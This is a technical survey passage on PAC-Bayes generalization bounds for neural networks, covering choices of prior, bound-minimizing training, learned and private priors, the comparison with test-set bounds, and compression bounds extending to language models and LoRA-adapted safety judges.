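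Dziugaite and Roy centred the prior on the random weights from which training started, rather than on zero. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, leaves a network's predictions unchanged, so a layer of 600 units has 600! equivalent arrangements. A prior centred on zero gives them all the same density, but a posterior around a trained network is centred on only one. Spreading the posterior evenly over all the arrangements could lower the divergence by up to ln(600!), about 3,240 nats, but computing its divergence appears intractable. Random initial weights already single out one arrangement, and training tends to stay near it. They report much better bounds with this prior than with one centred on zero.

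The other choice was the prior's width. After seeing the data, they selected it from a fixed list of values, each assigned a share of δ. The penalty for this is about 12 nats when the width is near their starting value of 0.05.

| | One hidden layer of 600 units | Two hidden layers of 1,200 units | One hidden layer of 600 units, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 471,000 | 2,384,000 | 472,000 |
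| KL divergence in nats | 5,144 | 8,558 | 201,131 |
| Training error of the randomised network | 0.028 | 0.029 | 0.112 |
| Test error of the randomised network | 0.034 | 0.035 | 0.503 |
| Bound | 0.161 | 0.223 | vacuous |

The ordinary network with 600 units had a test error of 0.018, so the noise that the bound requires nearly doubled the error. The bound of 0.161 is almost five times the randomised network's test error. It is still far below the 0.5 error of random guessing, even though the network has more than eight times as many weights as training examples. The KL divergence from the prior averages 0.011 nats per weight, about the same as if every weight kept its prior mean and had its standard deviation reduced by a tenth.

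For the last column, Dziugaite and Roy labelled every image at random, so no predictor can do better than 0.5 on new images. The ordinary network still fitted nearly all the labels, with a training error of 0.007. After the bound optimisation, the complexity term of the classic bound was 1.352, which by itself makes the bound vacuous. A posterior equal to the prior would have had a training error near 0.5 and a bound of about 0.52. Gradient descent did not come close to that in 500,000 steps, so the 1.352 partly reflects an unfinished optimisation.

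### The training loop

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues applied their method, PAC-Bayes with backprop, to the ten-class problem, using all 60,000 training images and several bounds as objectives. With a data-free prior, the method works as follows.

1. Draw the prior's centres at random, as for an ordinary network before training, and give every weight the same prior width. Start the posterior at the prior. Each weight has a centre μ and a number ρ, and its width is s = ln(1 + e^ρ), which is positive for every ρ.
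2. Draw a standard normal number V for every weight and set W = μ + sV.
3. Run the network with weights W on a batch of 250 images and compute the average clipped cross-entropy.
4. Compute the KL divergence from its formula and put the two numbers into the chosen bound, which gives the objective f.
5. Use backpropagation to find the derivative of f with respect to W. For μ, use this derivative as it stands. For ρ, multiply it by V/(1 + e^−ρ). Add to each the derivative that comes from the KL divergence.
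6. Move μ and ρ a small step against these derivatives, and go back to step 2, for 100 passes through the data.

The γ bound has one more parameter, which the method adjusts in turn with the posterior.

A single draw of the weights gives a gradient that is correct on average only if the objective is linear in the training loss. The classic bound is linear, as is the γ bound for a fixed γ. The gradients of the quadratic and kl bounds are slightly biased. In *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes*, Clerico, Deligiannidis and Doucet (2022) found that the slope of the kl bound for one trained network varied by less than one per cent over the range of training errors that single draws produced. They therefore treat the bias as negligible.

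### Computing the certificate after training

The certificate is computed separately from the training objective, once the posterior is final. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues certify the posterior's error rate with 150,000 sampled networks and two kl inversions, at a total failure probability of 0.035. Dziugaite and Roy used the same number of networks and the same failure probability.

Running 150,000 sampled networks on 60,000 images takes nine billion predictions. Even with this many draws, sampling adds about 0.0025 to the training error and 0.004 to the certificate for the fully connected network in the next table. With 10,000 draws, the certificate would be about 0.326 instead of 0.3155. Clerico and colleagues used 10,000 draws to compare settings and 150,000 only for their final figures.

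Most of this increase comes from the inequality, which allows for error rates that vary widely between networks, though in practice they hardly vary. In the MNIST experiments of Clerico and colleagues, the test errors of networks drawn from one posterior had a standard deviation of at most 0.005. With 10,000 draws, an inequality that uses the measured spread, such as the empirical Bernstein inequality, would add only about 0.0014 to the training error.

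Searching for good settings barely loosens the certificate. For data-free priors, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues tried seven prior widths, three learning rates and two values of momentum, which smooths the steps of gradient descent, and kept the run with the lowest certificate. The learning rate and momentum affect only the posterior, so trying several values does not loosen the bound. The seven widths define seven priors, and splitting δ among them adds ln 7, or 1.9 nats, to a divergence of several thousand. They observe that even 42 million combinations would barely change their certificates, since ln(42 million) is only 17.6. Selecting by certificate also requires neither the test images nor a validation set, whereas they had to set aside 2,400 images to tune the ordinary network.

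### Why the tighter certificate can go with the worse predictor

The next table gives their results with data-free priors for a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 600 units. The last objective, Bayes by backprop (Charles Blundell and others, 2015), is L̂(Q) + η KL(Q‖P)/n, with η set by hand.

| Training objective | KL divergence in nats | Training error | Test error | Certificate |
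|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic bound | 8,300 | 0.0951 | 0.0921 | 0.3155 |
| γ bound | 11,100 | 0.0742 | 0.0732 | 0.3275 |
| Classic bound | 4,900 | 0.1531 | 0.1411 | 0.3304 |
| Bayes by backprop | 41,100 | 0.0235 | 0.0293 | 0.5516 |

The quadratic objective gave the best certificate. Bayes by backprop gave the worst certificate but the best predictor, which made less than a third as many errors as the quadratic objective's. An ordinary network of the same shape had a test error of 0.0152.

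The certificate depends on only two properties of the posterior, its training error and its divergence from the prior, so it has to hold for every posterior with those two values, including ones that overfit badly. The two trained posteriors hardly overfit, with test and training error differing by 0.003 under the quadratic objective and 0.006 under Bayes by backprop. Nearly all of the gap between test error and certificate, 0.22 for the quadratic objective and 0.52 for Bayes by backprop, therefore comes from allowing for worse overfitting than these posteriors show.

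Minimising a bound gives up some accuracy to reduce this allowance. The λ in the gradient of the kl bound gives the rate at which training error trades off against divergence. At the solution found with the quadratic objective, lowering the training error by 0.001 improves the certificate as much as removing 89 nats of divergence. At the Bayes-by-backprop solution, the same reduction is equivalent to removing 236 nats. Moving from the first solution to the second lowered the training error by 0.072 but added 32,800 nats, or about 460 nats for each 0.001. This is more than either rate, so the certificate gets worse, although the test error falls from 9% to 3%.

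The divergence grows so fast because a more accurate network needs less noise on many weights and needs their distributions centred further from the random starting values. Each change adds little to the divergence, but there are hundreds of thousands of weights.

One can adjust this trade-off by giving the divergence less weight in training. The certificate remains valid because it still uses the full divergence. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues tried this with a small convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. Trained on the quadratic bound, it had a test error of 0.0513 and a certificate of 0.2165. When they multiplied the divergence by 0.001 during training, the test error fell to 0.0305 and the certificate rose to 0.2824. The same trade-off appeared when they chose η for Bayes by backprop. They selected the value with the best certificate, which was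 always 0.1, the largest they tried, although smaller values sometimes gave better predictors. Using Laplace distributions instead of Gaussians did not help this network. With Laplace distributions, its certificate for the quadratic objective was 0.2425.

### Training on the error rate itself

Clerico and colleagues removed the surrogate loss. The error count of a single sampled network has no useful gradient, but the probability of an error over the noise in the weights does. For a linear classifier, this probability is Φ̄(y(w·x)), and the last layer of a network is a linear classifier acting on the previous layer's outputs.

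The method draws random weights for all layers except the last. Given the resulting inputs to the last layer, each label's score is a sum of independent Gaussian weights times fixed numbers, so it is Gaussian, with simple formulas for its mean and variance. With two labels, the probability of an error is Φ̄ evaluated at the correct label's mean score minus the wrong label's, divided by the square root of the sum of the variances. If the means are 2 and 1 and both variances are ½, the probability is 0.16. With ten labels there is no such formula, so the method draws the correct label's score and computes the probability that every other score falls below it. The result changes smoothly with the centres and widths, so gradient descent can minimise the same loss that the certificate uses.

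They tested this on MNIST with data-free priors and nearly the same convolutional network as Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, whose best certificate for that network was 0.2165. Training directly on the error rate with the γ bound brought the certificate down to 0.1348 and the test error to 0.0272.

Clerico and colleagues also reran the older method, which trains on a surrogate, with their own training schedule and settings. Its certificate for the quadratic bound was 0.1594. With the same bound, training on the error rate instead of the surrogate lowered the certificate to 0.1380 and the test error from 0.0577 to 0.0374. About three quarters of the improvement in the certificate from 0.2165 to 0.1380 therefore came from better settings, and the rest from removing the surrogate.

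### What the choice of bound contributes

The gradient of every objective discussed here is a positive multiple of λ∇L̂(Q) + ∇KL(Q‖P), and the objectives differ only in λ. Tighter bounds give more weight to the training loss. When the training loss L̂(Q) is 0.05 and K is 0.065, λ is 0.72n for the classic bound, 0.77n for the quadratic bound, 1.12n for the newer closed form L̂(Q) + K + √(2L̂(Q)K), and 1.34n for the kl bound.

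In 2025 García-Pérez and colleagues trained networks on the last two of these and on the quadratic bound. They noted that recent work seems to have overlooked the direct gradient of the kl bound from 2009, though Clerico and colleagues had already used it for networks in 2022. They also corrected for the scale of the surrogate by tracking the ratio of the error rate to the clipped cross-entropy during training and multiplying the gradient of the cross-entropy by it. This gives the objective roughly the λ that suits a certificate for errors.

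For the fully connected MNIST network with data-free priors, the correction lowered the certificate from 0.425 to 0.345 for the quadratic bound, from 0.335 to 0.329 for the newer closed form, and from 0.356 to 0.325 for the kl bound. When the divergence was also multiplied by a tuned coefficient, all three objectives gave a certificate of 0.315.

García-Pérez and colleagues had predicted this. If two objectives differ only in λ, a suitable coefficient on the divergence makes any good minimum of one a stationary point of the other, where its gradient is zero. A tighter training bound therefore saves a search over coefficients but doesn't give a better certificate than that search would. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had already reported 0.315 for this architecture in 2021, using the quadratic bound and a search over prior widths. For this network, four years of better objectives made a good certificate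 easier to reach but didn't lower it.

On harder data, the choice of bound can determine whether training moves the posterior away from the prior. García-Pérez and colleagues trained a five-layer convolutional network with 12,266 weights on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour training photographs in ten classes. With both closed-form objectives, the posterior stayed at the prior and the certificate was above 0.9, whereas training with the kl bound gave a certificate of 0.756.

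A likely reason is the size of λ at the start of training. When the posterior equals the prior, K is only about 0.0002 and every bound gives the training loss very little weight, so the easiest way to keep the objective low is to leave the posterior at the prior. At an error rate of 0.9, however, λ is about 0.067n for the kl bound and 0.021n for the closed forms, so the kl bound gives the training loss about three times as much weight.

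Their best CIFAR-10 certificate with a data-free prior was 0.738, for a four-layer network with 9,946 weights. One with 315,722 weights reached 0.758. Both are not far below the 0.9 error rate expected from guessing, and deeper networks gave vacuous bounds.

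## How the prior may be chosen, and the comparison with a test set

A prior fixed without data puts almost all its probability on useless hypotheses. The fully connected network of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, with the random weights at the prior's centre, had a test error of 0.88, about the same as guessing among ten digits. Dziugaite and Roy (2018) trace loose bounds to such priors in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy*. A posterior that fits the data well differs greatly from such a prior, so the divergence between them is large, and it is usually the largest part of the bound.

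For two Gaussians of equal width σ, the divergence is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ². Suppose training moves the centre a distance of 10 from its random starting point, and the network tolerates noise of σ = 0.05 on every weight. The divergence is then 20,000 nats. With 60,000 examples, no training errors and δ = 0.05, the kl bound is 0.28. If the prior were instead centred a distance of 1 from the trained weights, the divergence would be 200 nats and the bound 0.0035. So a good prior has to be centred near where training will end up.

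The prior has to be independent only of the examples used to evaluate the bound, so one can build it from other data, for example by using a model pretrained elsewhere.

### Several priors at once

The simplest remedy is a union bound over priors, as already used for the prior's width. Choosing among M priors adds ln M to the divergence.

The gain can be very large. If a posterior over 500,000 weights has the same centre as the prior but half its width, the divergence is 159,000 nats. Choosing the prior's width from about 930 candidates between 0.0001 and 1, each one per cent larger than the last, adds only 6.8 nats through the union bound, and the nearest candidate leaves a divergence of at most about 12 nats.

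The same method does not work for the centre. Even with two candidate positions for each weight, there would be 2^500,000 priors, and the union bound would add 347,000 nats.

*On the Role of Data in PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) calculated how much the bounds could improve if every weight had its own ideal prior width. The resulting bounds are invalid, because the ideal widths depend on the posterior, but they show the most that adjusting the widths could achieve. The improvement was substantial when the prior was centred on the random starting point, but there was little or none when the centre came from training on a good share of the data.

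### A prior that depends on the source

The source of the data is fixed before anyone draws a sample, so a prior may depend on it. We don't know the source, but we can still use such a prior if we can bound the divergence without computing it. This idea, called localisation, shifts the prior towards hypotheses with a low population loss. It goes back to Catoni's 2007 monograph, among other work.

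Guy Lever, François Laviolette and John Shawe-Taylor used it in 2013 for the Gibbs posterior Q, which reweights a base distribution by exp(−λL̂). Their prior P reweights the same base distribution by exp(−λL), with the population loss in place of the training loss. Writing out the divergence in both directions and adding, the unknown normalising constants cancel:

KL(Q‖P) + KL(P‖Q) = λ( L(Q) − L̂(Q) ) + λ( L̂(P) − L(P) ).

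The classic bound with P as its prior limits both gaps on the right. The gap for P has no divergence term, because P is at zero distance from itself. With ℓ = ln(2√n/δ), solving for the divergence gives

KL(Q‖P) ≤ λ√(2ℓ/n) + λ²/(2n).

The bound on the divergence does not include the number of weights and can be computed without knowing P. With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the divergence is at most 26 nats for λ = 1,000, 1,008 nats for λ = 10,000, and 31,050 nats for λ = 60,000. In the last case the kl bound is 0.40 even with no training errors.

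Dziugaite and Roy point out that, for a given λ, this result puts the same limit on the divergence for every source, including one with random labels. If the posterior fits random two-class labels perfectly at some λ, its error on new examples is still 0.5, so the bound must be at least 0.5. The bound must then also be at least 0.5 for real labels at the same λ and training error. They found that networks sampled with a large λ overfit random labels but not real ones, so the bound is vacuous in cases where the actual gap between training and test error is small.

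John Langford and Avrim Blum (2003) looked for the best source-dependent prior for a given learning rule, which turns each sample S into a posterior Q(S). Let P* be the average of Q(S) over samples. For any other prior P,

E_S[KL(Q(S)‖P)] = E_S[KL(Q(S)‖P*)] + KL(P*‖P),

so P* gives the smallest average divergence. Dziugaite and colleagues call it the oracle prior, since computing it requires knowing the source. The divergence that remains is the mutual information between the sample and the hypothesis drawn, which measures how much the learner's output varies with the sample.

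### Private priors

Dziugaite and Roy build a prior from the whole sample but limit its dependence on any single example. A randomised procedure is ε-differentially private if replacing one example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε.

Cynthia Dwork and others proved in 2015 that the output of such a procedure is almost as good as independent of the sample. Suppose some event involving the sample and the output would have probability p if the output came from a separate sample. Then its actual probability is at most e^k p + β, where

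k = ε²n/2 + ε√( n ln(2/β)/2 ).

The event that matters here is a failure of the kl bound. Taking β = δ/2 and applying the bound with failure probability e^(−k)δ/2 keeps the total at δ, at the price of adding k + ln 2 to the divergence. After division by n, every Q satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

kl(L̂(Q)‖L(Q)) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(4√n/δ) )/n + ε²/2 + ε√( ln(4/δ)/(2n) ).

With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last two terms add up to 0.0056 for ε = 0.1, which has the same effect as 336 nats of divergence. For ε = 1 they add up to 0.51, and the bound is at least 0.40 even with zero training error and zero divergence.

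A small ε limits how much the prior can learn. A single draw from a Gibbs distribution with weight λ, for a loss between 0 and 1, is 2λ/n-private, so with 60,000 examples, ε = 0.1 allows λ to be at most 3,000. Since exact sampling is infeasible for networks, Dziugaite and Roy used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added noise, and proved that the bound still holds if the prior's centre is close enough to a private one. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues object that privacy was guaranteed only in the limit the procedure approaches, not for a finite run.

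On MNIST, with two hidden layers of 600 units, the tightest certificate from this method was 0.21, for a randomised network with a test error of 0.12. The bound of Lever and others gave 0.26 for the same network. When Dziugaite and Roy increased the weight on the training loss to 100,000, the test error fell to 0.06, but the certificate rose to 0.65 and the bound of Lever and others became vacuous.

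### Splitting the sample

Amiran Ambroladze, Emilio Parrado-Hernández and John Shawe-Taylor proposed a simpler method in 2007. They divided the sample in two, used one part to build the prior and evaluated the bound on the other. The prior doesn't depend on the evaluation part, so the usual theorem applies.

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues build the prior from the first n₀ of their n examples. They train an ordinary network on these examples from random weights, with dropout (randomly switching off units during training) to prevent overfitting, and centre the prior at the resulting weights. They then start the posterior at the prior and train it on all n examples. They compute the certificate on only the other n − n₀ examples, so the training error in the bound is the error on those examples, and n − n₀ replaces n everywhere in the formula. The posterior may also be trained on those examples because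 the bound holds for every posterior simultaneously.

In their MNIST experiments, n₀ was 30,000 out of 60,000. The table shows the 2021 results for training on the quadratic bound.

| Network and prior | Test error of the prior's centre | Test error of the posterior | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, data-free | 0.8792 | 0.0921 | 0.3155 |
| Fully connected, learned | 0.0202 | 0.0202 | 0.0279 |
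| Convolutional, data-free | 0.9478 | 0.0513 | 0.2165 |
| Convolutional, learned | 0.0104 | 0.0104 | 0.0155 |

For both networks, the learned prior reduced the certificate by more than a factor of ten. The divergence per example fell from 0.138 to 0.001 for the fully connected network and from 0.104 to 0.0001 for the convolutional one. But the posterior had the same test error, to four decimal places, as the network at the prior's centre.

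The published certificates with learned priors also look slightly too small. With 30,000 evaluation examples and the convolutional network's published training error of 0.0127, the kl bound gives 0.0157 even with zero divergence. The published certificates fit the formula with a sample size of 60,000. Unless the error on the evaluation half was lower than the published training error, the certificates should be roughly 0.029 to 0.032 for the fully connected network and 0.016 to 0.017 for the convolutional one. The CIFAR-10 certificates discussed below show the same pattern. Corrections of this size do not affect the comparison with data-free priors.

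Dziugaite and colleagues independently found similar gains. For the same fully connected architecture, a prior centred on the random starting point gave an average test error of 0.116 and a bound of 0.303. A prior trained on 70% of the data reduced these to 0.022 and 0.031. A 2019 preprint by Rivasplata and others had reported a test error of 0.014 and a bound of 0.023 without a learned prior, but Dziugaite and colleagues could not reproduce this, even after corresponding with Rivasplata's group. That group's later results without a learned prior, in the first row of the table above, are close to those of Dziugaite and colleagues.

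On CIFAR-10, Dziugaite and colleagues used a 20-layer residual network with about 270,000 weights. At the best split of the data, the randomised network had an error of about 0.20 and a bound of about 0.23, while ordinary training gave an error of about 0.16. For all their networks, the error kept falling as more of the data was used to choose the prior, up to about 90%.

### Why some examples are worth giving up

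Splitting leaves fewer examples to evaluate the bound. Even so, Dziugaite and colleagues showed that the oracle prior, which is the best possible prior for the full sample, does not always do better.

They use a bound in which the divergence enters linearly. For a parameter β between 0 and 1 fixed in advance,

L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q)/β + ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) ) / ( 2β(1 − β)n ).

The prior may also depend on part of the sample. The best such prior is the average posterior given that part, with the remaining examples still random, and is called a data-dependent oracle prior. If the part is a random fraction α of the sample, the average training error doesn't change and the denominator is multiplied by 1 − α. So the data-dependent prior gives a better bound on average exactly when it reduces the average of KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) by more than the fraction α. For example, using half of the data for the prior improves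 the bound on average if it more than halves this average.

This happens easily when some examples affect the result more than others. Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate it with a linear classifier trained on 100 examples. Each input consists of a short signal, which determines the label, and a long vector of random noise. The learner passes through the data once and adds yₜxₜ/t to its weights at step t, so early examples count for more. It then adds Gaussian noise to the weights.

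The random part of the inputs accumulates in the weights, with a variance proportional to the sum of 1/t². The first example contributes 61% of this sum, and the first 24 contribute about 98%. If the prior depends on these 24 examples, it can predict almost all of the accumulated noise, leaving 76 examples to evaluate the bound. Dziugaite and colleagues show that even the oracle prior for the full sample gives a vacuous bound here, whereas a prior based on the first 24 examples gives a bound of about 0.15.

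They tested whether ordinary network training behaves similarly. They ran stochastic gradient descent on all the data, and separately on only the first part of it, with the same initial weights and the same order of examples. The weights from the two runs were strongly correlated, and the correlation increased as the first part grew. With a prior centred on the weights from the shorter run and a posterior centred on those from the full run, they obtained a bound of about 0.11 for a small convolutional network on MNIST, where the best published bound had been 0.46. In every network they tested, the best bound came from a prior that used some data. They also found that the bound got looser when training continued to a lower training error, which suggests that the last stages of training move the weights in directions that the first part of the data doesn't predict.

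### Updating the prior in stages

A learned prior may be very good, but an ordinary data split makes no use of this when evaluating the bound. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Recursive PAC-Bayes* that the bound is evaluated in the same way whether the prior was trained on a few examples or many.

An earlier improvement, by Zakaria Mhammedi and others in 2019, uses the first part of the data to train a reference network h* as well as the prior. It writes the loss of the posterior as

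L(Q) = [ L(Q) − L(h*) ] + L(h*).

If Q and h* make mostly the same mistakes, the difference in brackets is zero on most examples, so its variance is small and a bound that takes the variance into account can be tight. The last term is the loss of a single fixed network, so a bound on it needs no divergence term. But the bounds on both terms still use only the second part of the data.

Wu and colleagues replace the reference network with the prior itself, scaled down by a factor such as ½:

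L(Q) = [ L(Q) − ½L(P) ] + ½L(P).

The prior P comes from the first part of the data, so it is also a posterior relative to an earlier, data-free prior P₀. A posterior may depend on any part of the sample, so a bound on L(P) can use all n examples, including those that trained P. The bound on the difference in brackets uses only the second part. The difference takes one of the values −½, 0, ½ or 1 on each example, and Wu and colleagues bound it by splitting it into three yes-or-no losses and inverting the binary kl for each. The same decomposition applies to L(P), so one can divide the data into many stages.

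With 60,000 MNIST images, they used eight stages of increasing size, from 469 images to 30,000. The certificate fell from 0.612 after the first stage to 0.421, 0.336, 0.267, 0.217, 0.185, 0.166 and finally 0.158. In the last stage, the limit on the bracketed difference was 0.074, and adding half of the previous certificate, 0.166, gives about 0.158. The final test error was 0.097. In the same experiments, an ordinary split gave a certificate of 0.408 and the method of Mhammedi and others gave 0.192. Recursion with only two stages gave 0.321, so the gain over Mhammedi and others here came from using many stages.

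These results are hard to compare with the earlier ones. Wu and colleagues' ordinary split had a test error of 0.371, whereas Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues got 0.0202 with an ordinary split on the same dataset. The recursive certificate of 0.158 is more than five times the 2021 certificate of 0.0279. So recursion clearly improved on weakly trained baselines, but the experiments don't show whether it would improve on a good split. Because of the factor ½, further stages cannot bring the certificate below 0.148 if the limit on the bracketed difference stays at 0.074.

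### The objection that this is a test set

The network at the centre of a learned prior does not depend on the evaluation examples, so these examples serve as an ordinary test set for it. For a single fixed network, the Chernoff test bound is the kl bound without the divergence term or the 2√n factor, and the exact binomial bound is tighter still.

Suppose the centre of the fully connected network's prior misclassifies 2.04% of the 30,000 evaluation images, the same as the posterior's published training error. With a failure probability of 0.035, the total that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues allow, the Chernoff bound is 0.0226 and the binomial bound is 0.0219. The published PAC-Bayes certificate for the posterior is 0.0279, and the kl bound would still be about 0.024 with zero divergence. The posterior's test error is no better than that of the prior's centre, so in this case it would be better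 to skip the posterior and use the test bound for the prior's centre.

García-Pérez and colleagues made this argument in October 2025 and left learned priors out of their experiments. They wrote that on harder tasks such as CIFAR-10, the approach becomes "equivalent to a train-test split pipeline" with added complexity. They cite the CIFAR-10 results of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, in which they see posteriors that have a negligible divergence from the prior and perform no better than it. The table shows some of these results, for priors trained on 50% or 70% of the data.

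| Network, data for the prior | Training objective | Test error of the prior's centre | Test error of the posterior | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 layers, 50% | Classic bound | 0.2518 | 0.2537 | 0.2901 |
| 9 layers, 50% | γ bound | 0.2518 | 0.2307 | 0.3730 |
| 9 layers, 50% | Bayes by backprop | 0.2518 | 0.2198 | 0.8633 |
| 15 layers, 70% | Classic bound | 0.1490 | 0.1475 | 0.1667 |
| 15 layers, 70% | γ bound | 0.1490 | 0.1437 | 0.2121 |
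| 15 layers, 70% | Bayes by backprop | 0.1490 | 0.1413 | 0.5572 |

The verdict is right about the posteriors with the best certificates, those trained on the classic bound. Their test errors differ from those of the prior's centre by less than 0.002, well within the noise of a test set of 10,000 images. If the prior's centre has the same error rate on the evaluation examples as on the test images, the Chernoff bound gives 0.259 for the 9-layer network and 0.157 for the 15-layer one, both below the PAC-Bayes certificates. The verdict isn't true of all the posteriors, however, because training the 9-layer network on the γ bound reduced the test error by two percentage points, although it also raised the certificate by eight points compared with the classic bound.

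### What the posterior can add

The standard reply is that the posterior in a PAC-Bayes bound can also learn from the evaluation examples, whereas a test set only evaluates a network. The table shows this learning, but the gains were smaller than those from training on all the data. An ordinary 9-layer network trained on 95% of the CIFAR-10 training set had a test error of 0.195, compared with 0.231 for the posterior trained on the γ bound. Only Bayes by backprop came close to ordinary training, and it matched it in the 15-layer case, but its certificates were too loose to be of much use.

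The posterior moves so little because of how the bound trades training error against divergence. At the solution for the fully connected MNIST network with a learned prior, lowering the training error by 0.001 improves the certificate as much as removing about 10 nats of divergence. With the data-free prior, the same reduction in error was equivalent to removing 89 nats. Once the prior is good and the error is low, minimising the bound therefore lets the posterior learn very little more from the evaluation data.

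When data are scarce, holding some back does more harm to the predictor, so the case for PAC-Bayes over a test set should be stronger there. Foong and colleagues tested this on artificial classification tasks with 30 to 60 points on a line. To make each method as good as they could, they trained a separate learner for each bound on 80,000 such tasks. When the prior used 40% of the points, the best PAC-Bayes bounds were slightly tighter than any Chernoff test bound. However, the tightest guarantee came from training on 40% of the points and applying the binomial bound to the other 60%.

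The PAC-Bayes learner, however, had the lower actual error. At the 40% split, its error was about half that of the learner with the test set. It is therefore the better choice here for someone who wants the smallest actual error and can accept a somewhat looser guarantee, but a test set is better if the aim is the smallest guaranteed error.

Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021), in *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks*, reached a conclusion more favourable to PAC-Bayes on four real datasets of 3,751 to 11,183 examples. They compared a PAC-Bayes network trained on all the data with an ordinary network trained with 10% held out for a test bound, and repeated the comparison after deleting up to 98% of the data at random. The two kinds of bound were similar on the full datasets, but the PAC-Bayes bounds were clearly tighter when at least 75% of the data was deleted. On the two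 smallest datasets, the test bounds rose to between 0.7 and 0.8, while the PAC-Bayes bounds stayed below 0.2 on one and 0.5 on the other.

Holding out only 10% of the data makes the test bound worse than it has to be. After deleting 98% of the Spambase dataset, 92 examples remain, and about nine of them form the test set. Even if the network classifies all nine correctly, the binomial bound is 0.31 at the failure probability of 0.035 that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues use. With half of the examples held out, it could be as low as 0.07. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues say that holding out 20% gave similar results, but Foong and colleagues got their best test bound by holding out 60%. For the PAC-Bayes bound, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues tried several splits and used the one with the best certificate. Choosing among four splits requires a correction of ln 4, or 1.4 nats, which is negligible for thousands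 of examples but raises K by 0.03 when only 46 evaluate the bound. The experiment shows that PAC-Bayes learning can be useful with very little data, but not that it beats a well-chosen test set.

### Choosing among many models

Another argument for PAC-Bayes certificates is that trying many settings and keeping the best barely loosens them, whereas keeping the setting with the best test error invalidates a plain test bound.

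Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues tested whether certificates can be used to choose between trained networks. They trained a convolutional network more than 600 times on 10% of the MNIST training data, varying the prior's width, the dropout rate, and the learning rate and momentum for both the prior and the posterior. Runs with lower certificates generally had lower test errors, most clearly among the most accurate networks. The same relation held for fully connected networks of different depths and widths. These results support using certificates to choose among runs with the same training objective, but not to compare objectives. With the learned prior, Bayes by backprop gave the fully connected network a lower test error than the quadratic bound did (0.0179 against 0.0202), but a certificate more than three times as high.

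A test-set bound also remains valid after selection if we apply a union bound. Choosing the best of 600 fixed networks on the same 30,000 examples adds ln 600, or 6.4 nats, and raises the Chernoff bound in the MNIST example from 0.0226 to 0.0242. That is still below the PAC-Bayes certificate of 0.0279. The PAC-Bayes bound has an advantage when the choice is not from a finite list, as when gradient descent adjusts hundreds of thousands of weights on the same examples used to evaluate the bound.

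## Bounds for compressed models, including language models

A union bound over 600 fixed networks adds only a small penalty because the list is short. Every network stored in a computer also belongs to a finite list, but for networks with a million 32-bit weights that list has 2 to the power 32 million entries, and a uniform prior over it would give a penalty of 22 million nats. A better prior gives more weight to networks with short descriptions, so the learner looks for a network that is both accurate and easy to compress.

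### Code lengths as prior probabilities

Suppose that, before seeing the data, we fix a code that writes each hypothesis as a string of bits. A hypothesis h whose code has ℓ(h) bits gets the prior weight 2^(−ℓ(h)). If the posterior is a point mass on the one hypothesis we have learned, then

KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/P(h)) = ℓ(h) ln 2,

so each bit costs 0.69 nats. Rounding the weights to finitely many values keeps this divergence finite. The certificate then applies to one particular network, with no random draws. In return, the learner gives up the saving that comes from spreading the posterior over many hypotheses that fit about equally well.

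The weights form a valid prior only if they add up to at most 1. Kraft's inequality guarantees this for a prefix-free code, in which no codeword is the beginning of another. The codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111, for example, have weights ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛. The set of all bit strings is not prefix-free, and its total weight is infinite because the strings of each length have a total weight of 1. A compressed file can be any bit string, so a prefix-free code for its length has to come before it. The Elias delta code, a standard code for whole numbers, needs 11 bits to encode a length of 80 and 16 bits to encode a length of 576.

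The decoder, the program that turns a string back into a network, must also be fixed before anyone sees the sample. Otherwise we could build the trained network into the decoder and let the single bit 0 stand for it. The decoder can contain anything that does not depend on the sample, including the architecture, the decompression software and the random number generator, without lengthening the code. Everything else must be in the code, including the choice of settings, but recording one choice out of a thousand takes only 10 bits.

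Many papers describe the construction using Solomonoff's prior, in which ℓ(h) is the length of the shortest program that outputs h. That length is uncomputable in general, but any actual prefix-free code gives an upper limit on it, and the certificate uses the length under that code.

### From image classifiers to language models

In 2018 Wenda Zhou and others obtained the first non-vacuous bound of this kind at the scale of ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They compressed a small image classifier to a few hundred kilobytes and bounded its error rate by 96.5%, compared with 99.9% for random guessing. In 2022 Sanae Lotfi and others trained networks within a small random subspace of the weights, which left far fewer numbers to encode. Their ImageNet bound was 93.5% with a data-free prior and 40.9% with a prior that used part of the data.

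In 2024, Lotfi and others trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, again restricting the weights so that they would compress well. They bounded its loss on new text by about 12 bits per token, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,257 tokens gives a loss of 15.6 bits. A second paper from the same year counted tokens instead of whole documents as examples, which made bounds for much larger models possible.

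### Describing only the change

If the decoder includes the pretrained model, the code for a fine-tuned model only has to describe how the two differ, and that difference is small. Lamb and colleagues use this to certify their safety judges, which mostly assess a language model's responses to prompts.

The usual way to fine-tune with few trainable parameters is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds to each weight matrix the product of two thin trainable matrices. In these experiments, a LoRA adaptor took 0.8 million to 28 million bits. A newer method, TinyLoRA, computes most of the update's factors from the pretrained weights, generates the rest from a random seed, and trains only a few numbers that set how strongly each fixed direction contributes. In the smallest version, all the matrices in a layer share a single trainable number.

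If a judge has 32 layers and one number per layer, rounding each number to 2 bits means the 32 numbers take 64 bits. Each rounded number is −1, 0 or 1, multiplied by a scale. If every layer has its own 16-bit scale, the scales take another 512 bits, for a total of 576. Lamb and colleagues use one scale for the whole model, which reduces the total to 80 bits, and call this variant LoRA-GT.

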